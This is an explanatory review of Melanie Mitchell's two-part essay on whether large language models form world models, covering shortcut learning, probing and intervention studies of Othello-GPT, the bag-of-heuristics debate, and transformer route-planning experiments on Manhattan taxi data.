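# Melanie Mitchell's "LLMs and World Models": the essay, its evidence and the responses

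## What did Mitchell ask, and what does she count as a world model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers disagree about what it learns in the process. It might form an internal model of the world the text describes, or it might rely on a very large collection of narrower rules. Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI, cognitive science and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, took up the question in a two-part essay posted on her Substack newsletter on 13 February 2025. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) covers the dispute and the meaning of "world model", and *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) covers the evidence, most of it from a small network trained on the board game Othello. She concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in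 LLMs, and that large collections of narrow rules might explain much of what looked like one.

### Networks that learned the wrong thing

Mitchell begins with systems older than today's LLMs. In one case, researchers trained a network to sort photos of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well on photos like those in its training set, but the researchers noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photos with rulers more often showed malignant lesions in their data. Such a rule is a heuristic, or shortcut. It usually gives the right answer in the situations seen in training but can fail badly outside them, as the ruler rule would if doctors used it to diagnose patients.

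In her second case, a system must decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right without grasping who paid whom, by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But the same rule also answers yes, wrongly, when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". For *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set with many such cases and ran four models on it, all of which scored well on the standard test. The models were almost always right when word overlap (or one of two stricter variants of it) gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

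The training data partly explains this. It contained 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that broke it. Of those, 133 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a model could handle them with another crude rule about the word "not" and keep the overlap rule.

The last case is a system that played the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard learning system called A3C on the ordinary game and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.60 points on the altered game, against 41.42 for the system the paper introduced. Mitchell takes this to mean that A3C had no notion of "paddle" or "ball" and was reacting to patterns of pixels. That can't fully explain the result, because Kansky and colleagues also trained a version whose input labeled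 the shapes and the parts of the paddle, and it still averaged only 11.10. They concluded that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and the paddle controls the ball. The size of the drop in performance is uncertain, because their comparison has no score for A3C on the unaltered game and the spread around the 0.60 average was about 20 points.

### The dispute over LLMs

LLMs are much less brittle than these systems, and Mitchell suggests three possible reasons. They may have memorized their training data and retrieve it approximately. They may have learned heuristics that are still brittle but far more numerous and detailed. Or they may have something like the world models that people seem to use.

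Mitchell's example of someone with the last view is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He put it forward in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recorded the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he grants that next-word prediction looks on the surface like learning statistical correlations. But he argues that a network has to represent the process that produced the text to compress those correlations really well, and that the text is "a projection of the world".

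The weak point is the step from good compression to a model of the process. That step holds if such a model is the easiest way for training to reach good predictions. But a network with billions of adjustable numbers may have room for an enormous number of rules instead, the possibility Mitchell ends up favoring. Sutskever has since sounded less sure about generalization, which a world model ought to provide. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

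She places Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, on the other side. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what LLMs do "universal approximate retrieval". An LLM rebuilds a likely continuation word by word rather than returning an exact stored record as a database does, so it recombines material and can't guarantee to reproduce even what it has memorized. His group tested this with planning problems such as Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement. GPT-4 solved about 30%. When the group gave the objects and actions meaningless names, which doesn't change the logic of the problems, GPT-4's score collapsed, while ordinary planning software was unaffected.

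That is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, though it can't distinguish retrieval from brittle rules keyed to the same words. A 2023 result on GPT-4 also settles little about the models of 2026. Kambhampati does think LLMs can be a rich source of approximate models of how a domain works, so long as people check those models and hand them to a proper planner. He mainly disputes the claim that LLMs can reason with what they have absorbed.

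LeCun objects more broadly. In *AI and the limits of language*, an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he argued that no system trained on words and sentences alone will reach human understanding. More recently, in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he complained that a pure LLM does no search or planning, so its makers must train it for every situation that may arise, and they always miss many uncommon questions. Nobody in this debate doubts that world models are worth having. Quanta Magazine lists LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila among those who think AI needs them.

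Mitchell cites a survey to show how split the field was. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. The target group was recently published authors, and 327 of them responded. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that one could.

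This is a rough gauge of the world-model dispute, because the statement concerns what some future model could do and the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined. The even split also partly reflects who replied. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% of those in Europe.

### Four tests for a world model

Mitchell notes that "world model" has no agreed definition and quotes three. The loosest requires only internal representations that "simulate aspects of the external world". Another requires them to preserve the environment's causal structure, as far as is necessary for the agent's tasks. The longest adds that they should capture real processes at an abstract level and in "algorithmically efficient forms", so that the agent can get answers from them with little further work.

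She reduces these to four requirements, which she uses as tests in Part 2. A world model must be causal, abstract (compressed, rather than a large set of statistical associations), easy for the agent to use, and relevant to what the agent does. Her example is a street photo with a woman on a cell phone, a man and a dog near a crosswalk. People can see at a glance why everyone in it is behaving as they are, and can also say what would probably happen if an approaching driver honked.

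The essay shifts between two meanings of "causal". In the definitions, a representation is causal if it captures what causes what in the world. In Part 2, Mitchell counts the test as passed for the Othello network because changing its internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. That makes the representation a cause of the network's behavior, which is a different property. A printed tide table, for example, can cause a captain to sail at six without representing the moon's effect on the tides.

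In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, "world model" has a narrower meaning, which Mitchell leaves to a footnote. It is a system that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. LeCun uses the term this way in his conversation with Manyika. Companies now also apply it to products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) includes video generators among world models, though they produce what a viewer would see without explicitly representing three-dimensional structure. In all these cases engineers set out to build a predictor of some environment, whereas Mitchell asks whether something similar arises unplanned inside a network trained only to continue text.

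### From look-up table to simulator

Being a world model can be a matter of degree. Mitchell borrows a scale from a blog post by Jacob Andreas of MIT, who also presented most of the scale in a 2024 lecture, *Language Models as World Models*. It ranks models by the questions a user can answer with them. The running example is the solar system, and most of the questions below come from Mitchell and Andreas.

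| Model of the solar system | A question it can answer | A question it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table (stored answers to a fixed list of questions) | Which planet is largest, if that is on the list | Which is second largest, if that is not |
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery (a clockwork model with a crank) | When will the planets next line up? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
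| Gravitational simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Would crops survive the change? |

The more powerful models on the scale take more work to use. As Andreas points out, someone has to crank the orrery to the right starting position, and a simulator takes still more setup and far more computation. This is in tension with the requirement that a world model be easy to use. Every model on the scale also needs a user, and Mitchell says that what plays that role inside a brain or a network is still poorly understood.

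She puts LLMs fairly low. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers, and the layout of those lists can mirror geography or the order of events, which makes it a map. The ability to track who is doing what in a story is closer to an orrery, because it follows some changes over time without representing causes in the wider world. She knew of little evidence that LLMs have detailed causal simulators. Andreas had reached much the same view, placing LLMs between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text. He added that they may start to move higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

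### Looking inside a network

Placing a network on this scale requires examining what it computes. LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network built in layers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer recalculates every list, drawing on the other tokens in the input. The transformer then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Othello-GPT, the network at the center of Part 2, works the same way, except that its tokens are moves in a game.

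A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a chosen fact from those activations. Researchers feed the network inputs for which they know the fact, record the activations, train the probe on these pairs without changing the network, and test it on new inputs. For activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, a linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*, and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can detect combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as whether two activations have the same sign.

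A nonlinear probe's extra power makes its success harder to interpret. If the activations contained only a compressed copy of the moves so far, a strong enough nonlinear probe could still work out the board from them. Mitchell stresses that the probe, rather than the model, would then have computed the board. Success with a linear probe is harder to explain this way.

Andreas describes an experiment of this kind on small language models. The text listed beakers of colored liquid and then gave instructions to pour, mix and empty them. A linear probe recovered the final state of about 75% of the beakers, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing changes. He acknowledges that a network could do quite well by noting which beakers the word "empty" had been applied to, though heuristics like this did slightly worse than the probe.

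A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. BERT, the strongest of the four models in the sentence test, was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. Yet McCoy and colleagues found that it scored 0% on the trap that swapped the two.

Researchers therefore use a second technique, intervention, in which they change the activations on purpose and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the beaker experiment, Andreas and his students took the representation of the first beaker from a text in which that beaker ends up empty, and the representation of the second beaker from a text in which the second ends up empty. They then combined the two representations, which together matched neither text. The model produced instructions that fit two empty beakers much more often than instructions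 that fit either of the original situations.

They also edited facts. In a small LLM, they subtracted the activations for "works for Google" from the representation of Sundar Pichai's name and added those for "works for Apple". The model then wrote about Pichai at Apple, but described him as a vice president. Andreas told his audience that the model would still answer "Pichai" if asked who runs Google, because the edit hadn't changed the representation of Google. He compared the edit to tearing a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

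## Does Othello-GPT represent the board?

In a board game, researchers always know the exact state of the world that a transformer is supposed to represent, which is rare in the search for world models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves and then searched its activations for a representation of the board.

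### The game and the network

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black goes first. Every move must trap at least one enemy disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's color. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

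If Black opens at E3, for instance, the white disc on E4 flips to black. White can answer at D3, which flips D4 to white. Discs never leave the board, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied. To know who holds them, one has to follow all the flips, and a single move can flip discs several squares away.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and the tokens don't indicate that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to learn. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

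The network can't have managed this by memorizing whole games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the new copy's error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

### Two kinds of probe

To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes at each layer, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained copy of the network, so training the network had lowered the error rate only slightly. Nonlinear probes did much better, with an error rate that fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but in a nonlinear form.

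Mitchell found this evidence unconvincing, because a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from a stored copy of the moves. The objection is now standard, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same caution about these probes.

Li and colleagues had already run two controls relevant to the objection that the probe computes the board itself. When they trained the same nonlinear probes on the untrained network, the error rate stayed at about 26%. An untrained network still passes on some information about the moves, so a probe that could compute the board from any trace of them should have done better. The trend across layers is also evidence against the objection, because the moves are available from the start, yet the probes kept improving up to the seventh layer. But a weaker version of the objection remains possible. Training might arrange the copy of the moves more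 conveniently than random weights do, or later layers might contain partial results, and the probe might then compute the rest.

The other control was an intervention on the network's activations. The researchers gave the network a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth on, because a later layer could otherwise restore the original disc. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it.

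In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the activations hold only a copy of the moves, since no legal list of moves produces such a board.

This evidence still didn't show that the network represents "E6 is black" directly. The network might represent simpler facts, which the probe then combines. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda thought the interventions had found something real, but was wary of a method that changes activations in whatever way produces the desired probe output. He also reports a private disagreement in which Chris Olah of Anthropic predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

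### Mine and yours

Nanda, who is now at Google DeepMind, found the simpler facts in about 20 hours of work. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when it was one player's turn, and to the opposite colors when it was the other's. That makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. If every disc changed color, Black's legal moves would become White's.

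Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". In the last layer they probed, accuracy was 99.5% with these labels, compared with 74.4% with "black", "white" and "empty".

The labels matter because a disc's label can change while its color stays the same. After Black plays E3 in the opening above, the disc on E4 is black and White is about to move, so the disc is "yours". After White replies at D3, the disc is still black, but it is Black's turn, so the disc is now "mine". Suppose the activations contain a number *m*, which is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and a number *t*, which is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The product of *m* and *t* then gives the disc's color, with +1 for black and −1 for white.

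| About to move | The disc is | *m* × *t* | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (*t* = +1) | mine (*m* = +1) | +1 | black |
| Black (*t* = +1) | yours (*m* = −1) | −1 | white |
| White (*t* = −1) | mine (*m* = +1) | −1 | white |
| White (*t* = −1) | yours (*m* = −1) | +1 | black |

A linear probe would need a score *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive for black and negative for white. The two black rows require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. The two white rows require −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* < 0, which gives *c* < 0, so no weights satisfy all four inequalities. A nonlinear probe can separate the black rows from the white ones, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned to do this by combining the two facts.

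The earlier linear scores fit this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the original data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colors of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time, roughly what the linear probes achieved. When Nanda trained linear probes only on positions with the same player to move, which keeps *t* constant, they were almost perfect even with the old labels.

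So Mitchell's suspicion was partly right. The nonlinear probe probably computed something that the activations didn't encode directly, but it needed only one small step per square and didn't have to replay the whole game.

Accounts differ on what "mine" refers to. Mitchell says it is the color of the player who moved last. Nanda and colleagues call black "mine" on odd timesteps and white "mine" on even ones, which is unclear unless one knows whether the count starts at zero or one. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, say that it is Black's turn to play on odd timesteps. Nanda's post agrees, so "mine" is the color of the player about to move, and Mitchell has it the wrong way round. This doesn't affect her argument, because she only swaps the two names and a linear probe can do equally well with either.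 It does affect how to read individual results, since a disc that has just flipped is always "yours" under the papers' convention.

The new labels also allowed a much simpler intervention. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, pushing them toward "mine", "yours" or "empty" for one square. The older method had searched step by step for a change that satisfied the probe. Flipping a disc the new way cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case, slightly better than the older method's 0.12, and erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. Since such a crude edit works this well, the later stages of the network very probably use the board in this form.

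### Mitchell's change of mind, and other games

This work convinced Mitchell at least that Othello-GPT represents the board. She writes that it impressed her even more after she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. She doesn't describe what they tried in her essay, so it's hard to know how demanding their test was. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a check with published methods, also reports a linear representation of the board, generally clearer in later layers. Changing that representation at certain layers changed the predicted move.

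Mitchell says Othello-GPT's model of the board meets two of her four criteria for a world model, being causal and relevant to the task, but that nobody has yet shown it to be abstract or easy to use. Her caution about ease of use is a little puzzling, because earlier in the essay she explains that a successful linear probe would show that one can easily get answers about the board from the activations.

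She also mentions similar evidence from chess and mazes. Li and colleagues took their approach from an earlier chess study by Shubham Toshniwal and others (2021). The models in that study appeared to track the board, but it didn't examine how. Later researchers probed the internals of chess and maze models. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report representations organized like Othello-GPT's, with one feature for each cell.

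Their own network, trained on solving steps for 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, works differently. It completed 97.5% of new grids correctly, but linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy. As in Othello, these first probes had tested for the wrong facts. Probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. When Kniazev and Fijalkow edited those features to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already there, its top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

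A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing. But a researcher who keeps trying new labels until a probe succeeds may find a match that means little, which is one reason to give the interventions more weight than the probe scores.

### How much a good probe score proves

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately the Othello board can be predicted without tracking flips. A predictor given only a record of which player placed each disc reaches 80% accuracy when squares are labelled black, white or empty. Linear probes reach 74% with the same labels, so their score is not evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. When "mine" and "yours" replace black and white, the predictor reaches 81% and a linear probe reaches 99%. Garg calculates that the probe closes 92% of the gap between the predictor and a perfect score.

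This is the most direct test so far of Mitchell's worry about stored moves, and the linear result passes it. However, a predictor that extracted more from the moves would shrink the gap, so less could be attributed to the network.

Mitchell trusts linear probes too much when she writes that they aren't powerful enough to compute the board from a stored copy of the moves. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this depends on how the network stores its input. If the network mixes the input in enough different nonlinear ways, even random ones, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input by taking a weighted sum of the results. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered a pair of coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide.

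Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest running the prediction in reverse, from the probed facts to the activations, to see how much of the variation in the activations those facts explain. In DINOv3, a vision model, linear probes explained 88% of the variation in objects' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations. The probe ignores the rest, which might affect how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They tested only vision models and leave board-game probes to future work, so it is still unclear how much of Othello-GPT's activity concerns the board.

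A linear probe on an untrained Othello-GPT would help rule out the random-mixing explanation. Nanda and colleagues report that such a probe was right only about 35% of the time, which is odd because always answering "empty" should give about 53%. Li and colleagues' figure of 71% to 73% looks more believable, but they used the old labels. Garg's comparison and the interventions are better grounds for confidence.

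Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and all seven had error rates below 0.1% on the full set of random games. They then fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the results were. The similarity scores on random games ranged from 73% to 97%, which they call considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier papers provided.

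The evidence from comparing networks looks weaker. Two networks trained on the same games might resemble each other because both represent the board, or because both store the moves or have learned the same shortcuts. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and had error rates of 27% to 38% on random games, so what they shared wasn't a reliable representation of the board. Even the fully trained models had error rates of roughly 3% to 6% when producing two moves in a row. If a network tracked the board perfectly, its second move should be hardly any less accurate than its first.

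Lee and colleagues offer better evidence that Othello-GPT has learned the board's layout. A full set of linear probes has 192 parts, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The researchers trained a more structured probe that builds these parts from one list of numbers per square and one per label. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters. When they matched squares by the similarity of their lists, about 60% of the closest matches were neighbors on the board, far more than in either of two control versions. They don't claim that the network itself stores squares and labels separately.

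### Is the board just another statistic?

A commenter on Mitchell's essay raised a more basic doubt. Every list of moves leads to exactly one board, so the board must correlate with the moves. The commenter therefore asked why finding the board in the activations should show that the network has learned anything beyond the statistics of the moves.

The reader is right that the correlation alone can't show this, but the interventions can. After an edit, the input still lists the original moves, but the predictions follow the board that the edited activations correspond to. For boards that no legal game can reach, the training data contains no examples of what comes next. This is close to what the reader asked for, a situation in which the statistics of the moves can't explain the output.

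Othello-GPT learned its representation of the board entirely from regularities in lists of moves, so in that sense the representation is statistical too. But what matters is whether the model uses it to predict moves, and the interventions show that to a large extent it does.

These experiments don't show how compact Othello-GPT's knowledge of the game is. Each edit changes a single square, so even an impossible board looks ordinary almost everywhere. A network with a huge number of rules about small groups of squares might pass the same test.

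## Does Othello-GPT use one model of the game or many local rules?

The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board. They don't show how it works out the board from the moves played, or the legal next moves from the board. It might follow a compact procedure, like the one in a rule book, or it might use a bag of heuristics, a large number of narrow rules whose combined effects produce the output.

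A bag of heuristics could produce an accurate representation of the board, just as a forecaster could draw an accurate weather map from a thousand rules of thumb instead of the equations of the atmosphere. Evidence that Othello-GPT uses such heuristics therefore wouldn't contradict the probe and intervention results, but it would count against the model meeting Mitchell's requirement that a world model be abstract.

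### A rule about four squares

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training program created by Nanda published an interim report on how the network works. Mitchell bases much of her argument on it.

Their clearest example is a neuron in layer 1 (researchers number the eight layers from 0 to 7). It activates when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", meaning those discs belong to the player who just moved. This is plausible because D4, one of the four central squares, always has a disc, and the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against it. If so, all three now belong to the player who moved.

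But A4 may have been legal for another reason, such as a line of discs along the A column. In that case the discs in row 4 may not have flipped, and the neuron pushes the network towards the wrong answer for some of them. The students found that when B4 or C4 is really "mine", the network still gets those squares right but needs more layers to do so. A neuron in layer 0 prevents another kind of mistake by suppressing the A4 neuron if B4 doesn't appear among the earlier moves, since B4 must then be empty.

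The students conjecture that the network tells "mine" from "yours" by adding up many rules like this. Its representation of a square often swung back and forth across the early layers, as one would expect if the rules gave conflicting results. They also found neurons that respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

Still, one rule worked out in detail is weak evidence about how the network computes the state of all 64 squares. The students said they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

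### From the board to a legal move

The students had much broader evidence about how the network chooses legal moves. They called each line of discs that can make a move legal, including the new disc, a "pattern". They looked for neurons that detect any of a group of patterns for the same move.

The students scored each neuron with F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is how often a pattern is present when the neuron is active, and recall *R* is how often the neuron is active when the pattern is present. A score above 0.99 requires both to be above 98%. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 that were tied to a single move covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns they counted. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the students lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons from other layers and neurons not tied to a single move.

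The true coverage is probably higher. The two ends of a pattern must be at least two squares apart, and either end can be the new disc, so a line of *n* squares contains (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) patterns. The total across all rows, columns and diagonals is 1,036. But 76 of these can't occur, because they require playing on one of the four central squares, which are never empty. The students' neurons would cover about 81% of the remaining 960 patterns at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

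"Heuristics" is a slightly odd name for these rules, because heuristics can fail, whereas the full list of patterns for a square defines exactly when a move there is legal. The list is long and specific to one board, so it isn't abstract, but it can still be reliable.

Turning off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though this was far more than the 0.03% change for other moves. Either many neurons contribute to predicting each move or the network has other ways of predicting it.

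Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity through a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in activity that the tree accounts for. They limited each tree to four questions in a row, yet R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

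They then tested whether these neurons affect the moves in the way the trees suggest. For each playable square, they picked one pattern that makes a move there legal and set the matching neurons to zero. The move lost more than 90% of its probability in 28.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 9.4% of the positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons contribute to the moves that their trees describe but only partly explain them, and Singh and colleagues infer that their account is missing other mechanisms.

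Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of this. From about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. If the network always worked out legal moves from its internal representation of the board, that representation should be right before the moves are.

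One possible reason is that an empty square is more likely to be legal late in the game, so a cruder rule may be enough. But the network still uses its internal representation of the board by then, because editing that representation after move 30 cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per case. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job.

The evidence for local rules is weakest for how Othello-GPT computes the board, the part of its processing most like a world model. Singh and colleagues found most of their rule-based neurons in layers 5 and 6, and describe the earlier layers as building the board in a more distributed way. They also cite a 2025 study by Maar, which found "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. They say these circuits are not rule-based.

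That fits another result from Nanda and colleagues, who found that the network linearly represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions moved toward the board on which that disc hadn't flipped, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. If Othello-GPT relies heavily on circuits like Maar's, "bag of heuristics" is a better description of how it picks moves than of how it keeps track of the game.

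### Epicycles and bigger boards

Mitchell thinks that, if the students are right, Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's model of the heavens than like a modern orrery. Ptolemy added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' circular paths, and his model predicted their positions fairly well. In her view, Othello-GPT is neither easy to use nor abstract, and it couldn't easily adapt to a new situation such as a 10×10 board.

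The students' work supports Mitchell's point about abstraction. They report that the A4 rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. By symmetry, the same rule would work equally well one row down, for A5, B5, C5 and D5, but the network has to learn it separately, whereas a person needs to learn how trapping works only once.

Othello-GPT would fail on a 10×10 board however abstract its knowledge was, because the board has 96 playable squares and the network has tokens for only 60. A fairer test would add the missing tokens, train the network briefly on the bigger board, and see whether it learned faster than a new network. Mitchell cites no experiment like this. *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a similar network trained from scratch on a 6×6 board, so it doesn't test whether knowledge transfers between board sizes.

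### What can eight layers do?

The best reply to the students came from a reader of their report, who argued that a network like this may not be able to do much better. A person following a game works out the board after move 30 by updating the board after move 29. Othello-GPT can't do this because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If it finishes computing its boards in layer 5, for example, the finished board for move 29 comes too late to use in computing the board for move 30. Nanda and colleagues note that replaying a whole game one move at a time would take up to 60 layers.

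The network therefore has to work out many flips at once from partly computed boards. The reader suggested that these partial results are guesses, probably right, that later layers can correct. The reader also doubted that a general rule would take less computation, because the network would still have to apply it separately at every square.

Another commenter compared the network to an ordinary program for finding legal moves. The program is obviously an algorithm when written as a few nested loops, but it would look like a mass of unrelated local rules if a computer ran all of its checks at once. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a short recipe could generate the rules for a board of any size.

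The pattern neurons come close to meeting this standard, since the definition of a legal move generates the whole list. The A4 rule fits less well because it leaves out some of the conditions for a flip. But even if a short recipe could generate every rule in the network, the network might not contain that recipe, and without it the rules wouldn't extend to a bigger board. The commenters' argument is therefore a good answer to the charge that Othello-GPT is needlessly complicated, but it doesn't resolve Mitchell's doubt about abstraction.

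The argument from depth is also inconclusive. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that shallow transformers can in principle represent any system with a finite number of states. Othello is such a system, though it has so many possible positions that an exact solution may not fit in a network the size of Othello-GPT. An LLM can also get around the depth limit by writing out its reasoning, since each step it writes becomes input for the next.

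### Taxi rides and detours

Mitchell says other researchers have found similar collections of heuristics that probably underlie transformers' imperfect arithmetic and route planning. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points from real rides and generated three sets of routes between them: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random routes.

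The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated the same place consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. They sampled 30 continuations that a network accepted after one route, and counted a failure if it rejected any of them after the other. In a separate test, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. They also ran both tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, using sequences of moves instead of routes.

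| Training data | Passed the consistency test | Valid routes or games, no detours | Valid with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with imitated traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

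The networks trained on shortest routes clearly hadn't learned a usable map of Manhattan, even though a probe could recover the current location from their activations. The evidence is mixed for the network trained on random routes. The map that researchers reconstructed from its directions had streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. Yet all of its routes were valid when 10% of the turns were random, and 97% were still valid when half were.

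The last row matters most for Mitchell's argument, but the paper's main text plays it down by saying that the Othello results show the same incoherence as the maps. Only the championship network showed that incoherence. The network trained on random games is the kind in which the students found their local rules, and it passed nearly every test. Even when it had a 50% chance at each move of being forced to play the legal move it ranked lowest, it completed 97% of games without an illegal move. A network that uses a bag of heuristics therefore doesn't have to be brittle.

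However, the network trained on random moves is robust to random detours because its training games already contained similar moves. The same detours take a network trained on championship games into positions that experts would rarely reach. The result therefore shows that local rules can cover ordinary Othello thoroughly, but it provides little evidence about how well they would work if the game changed.

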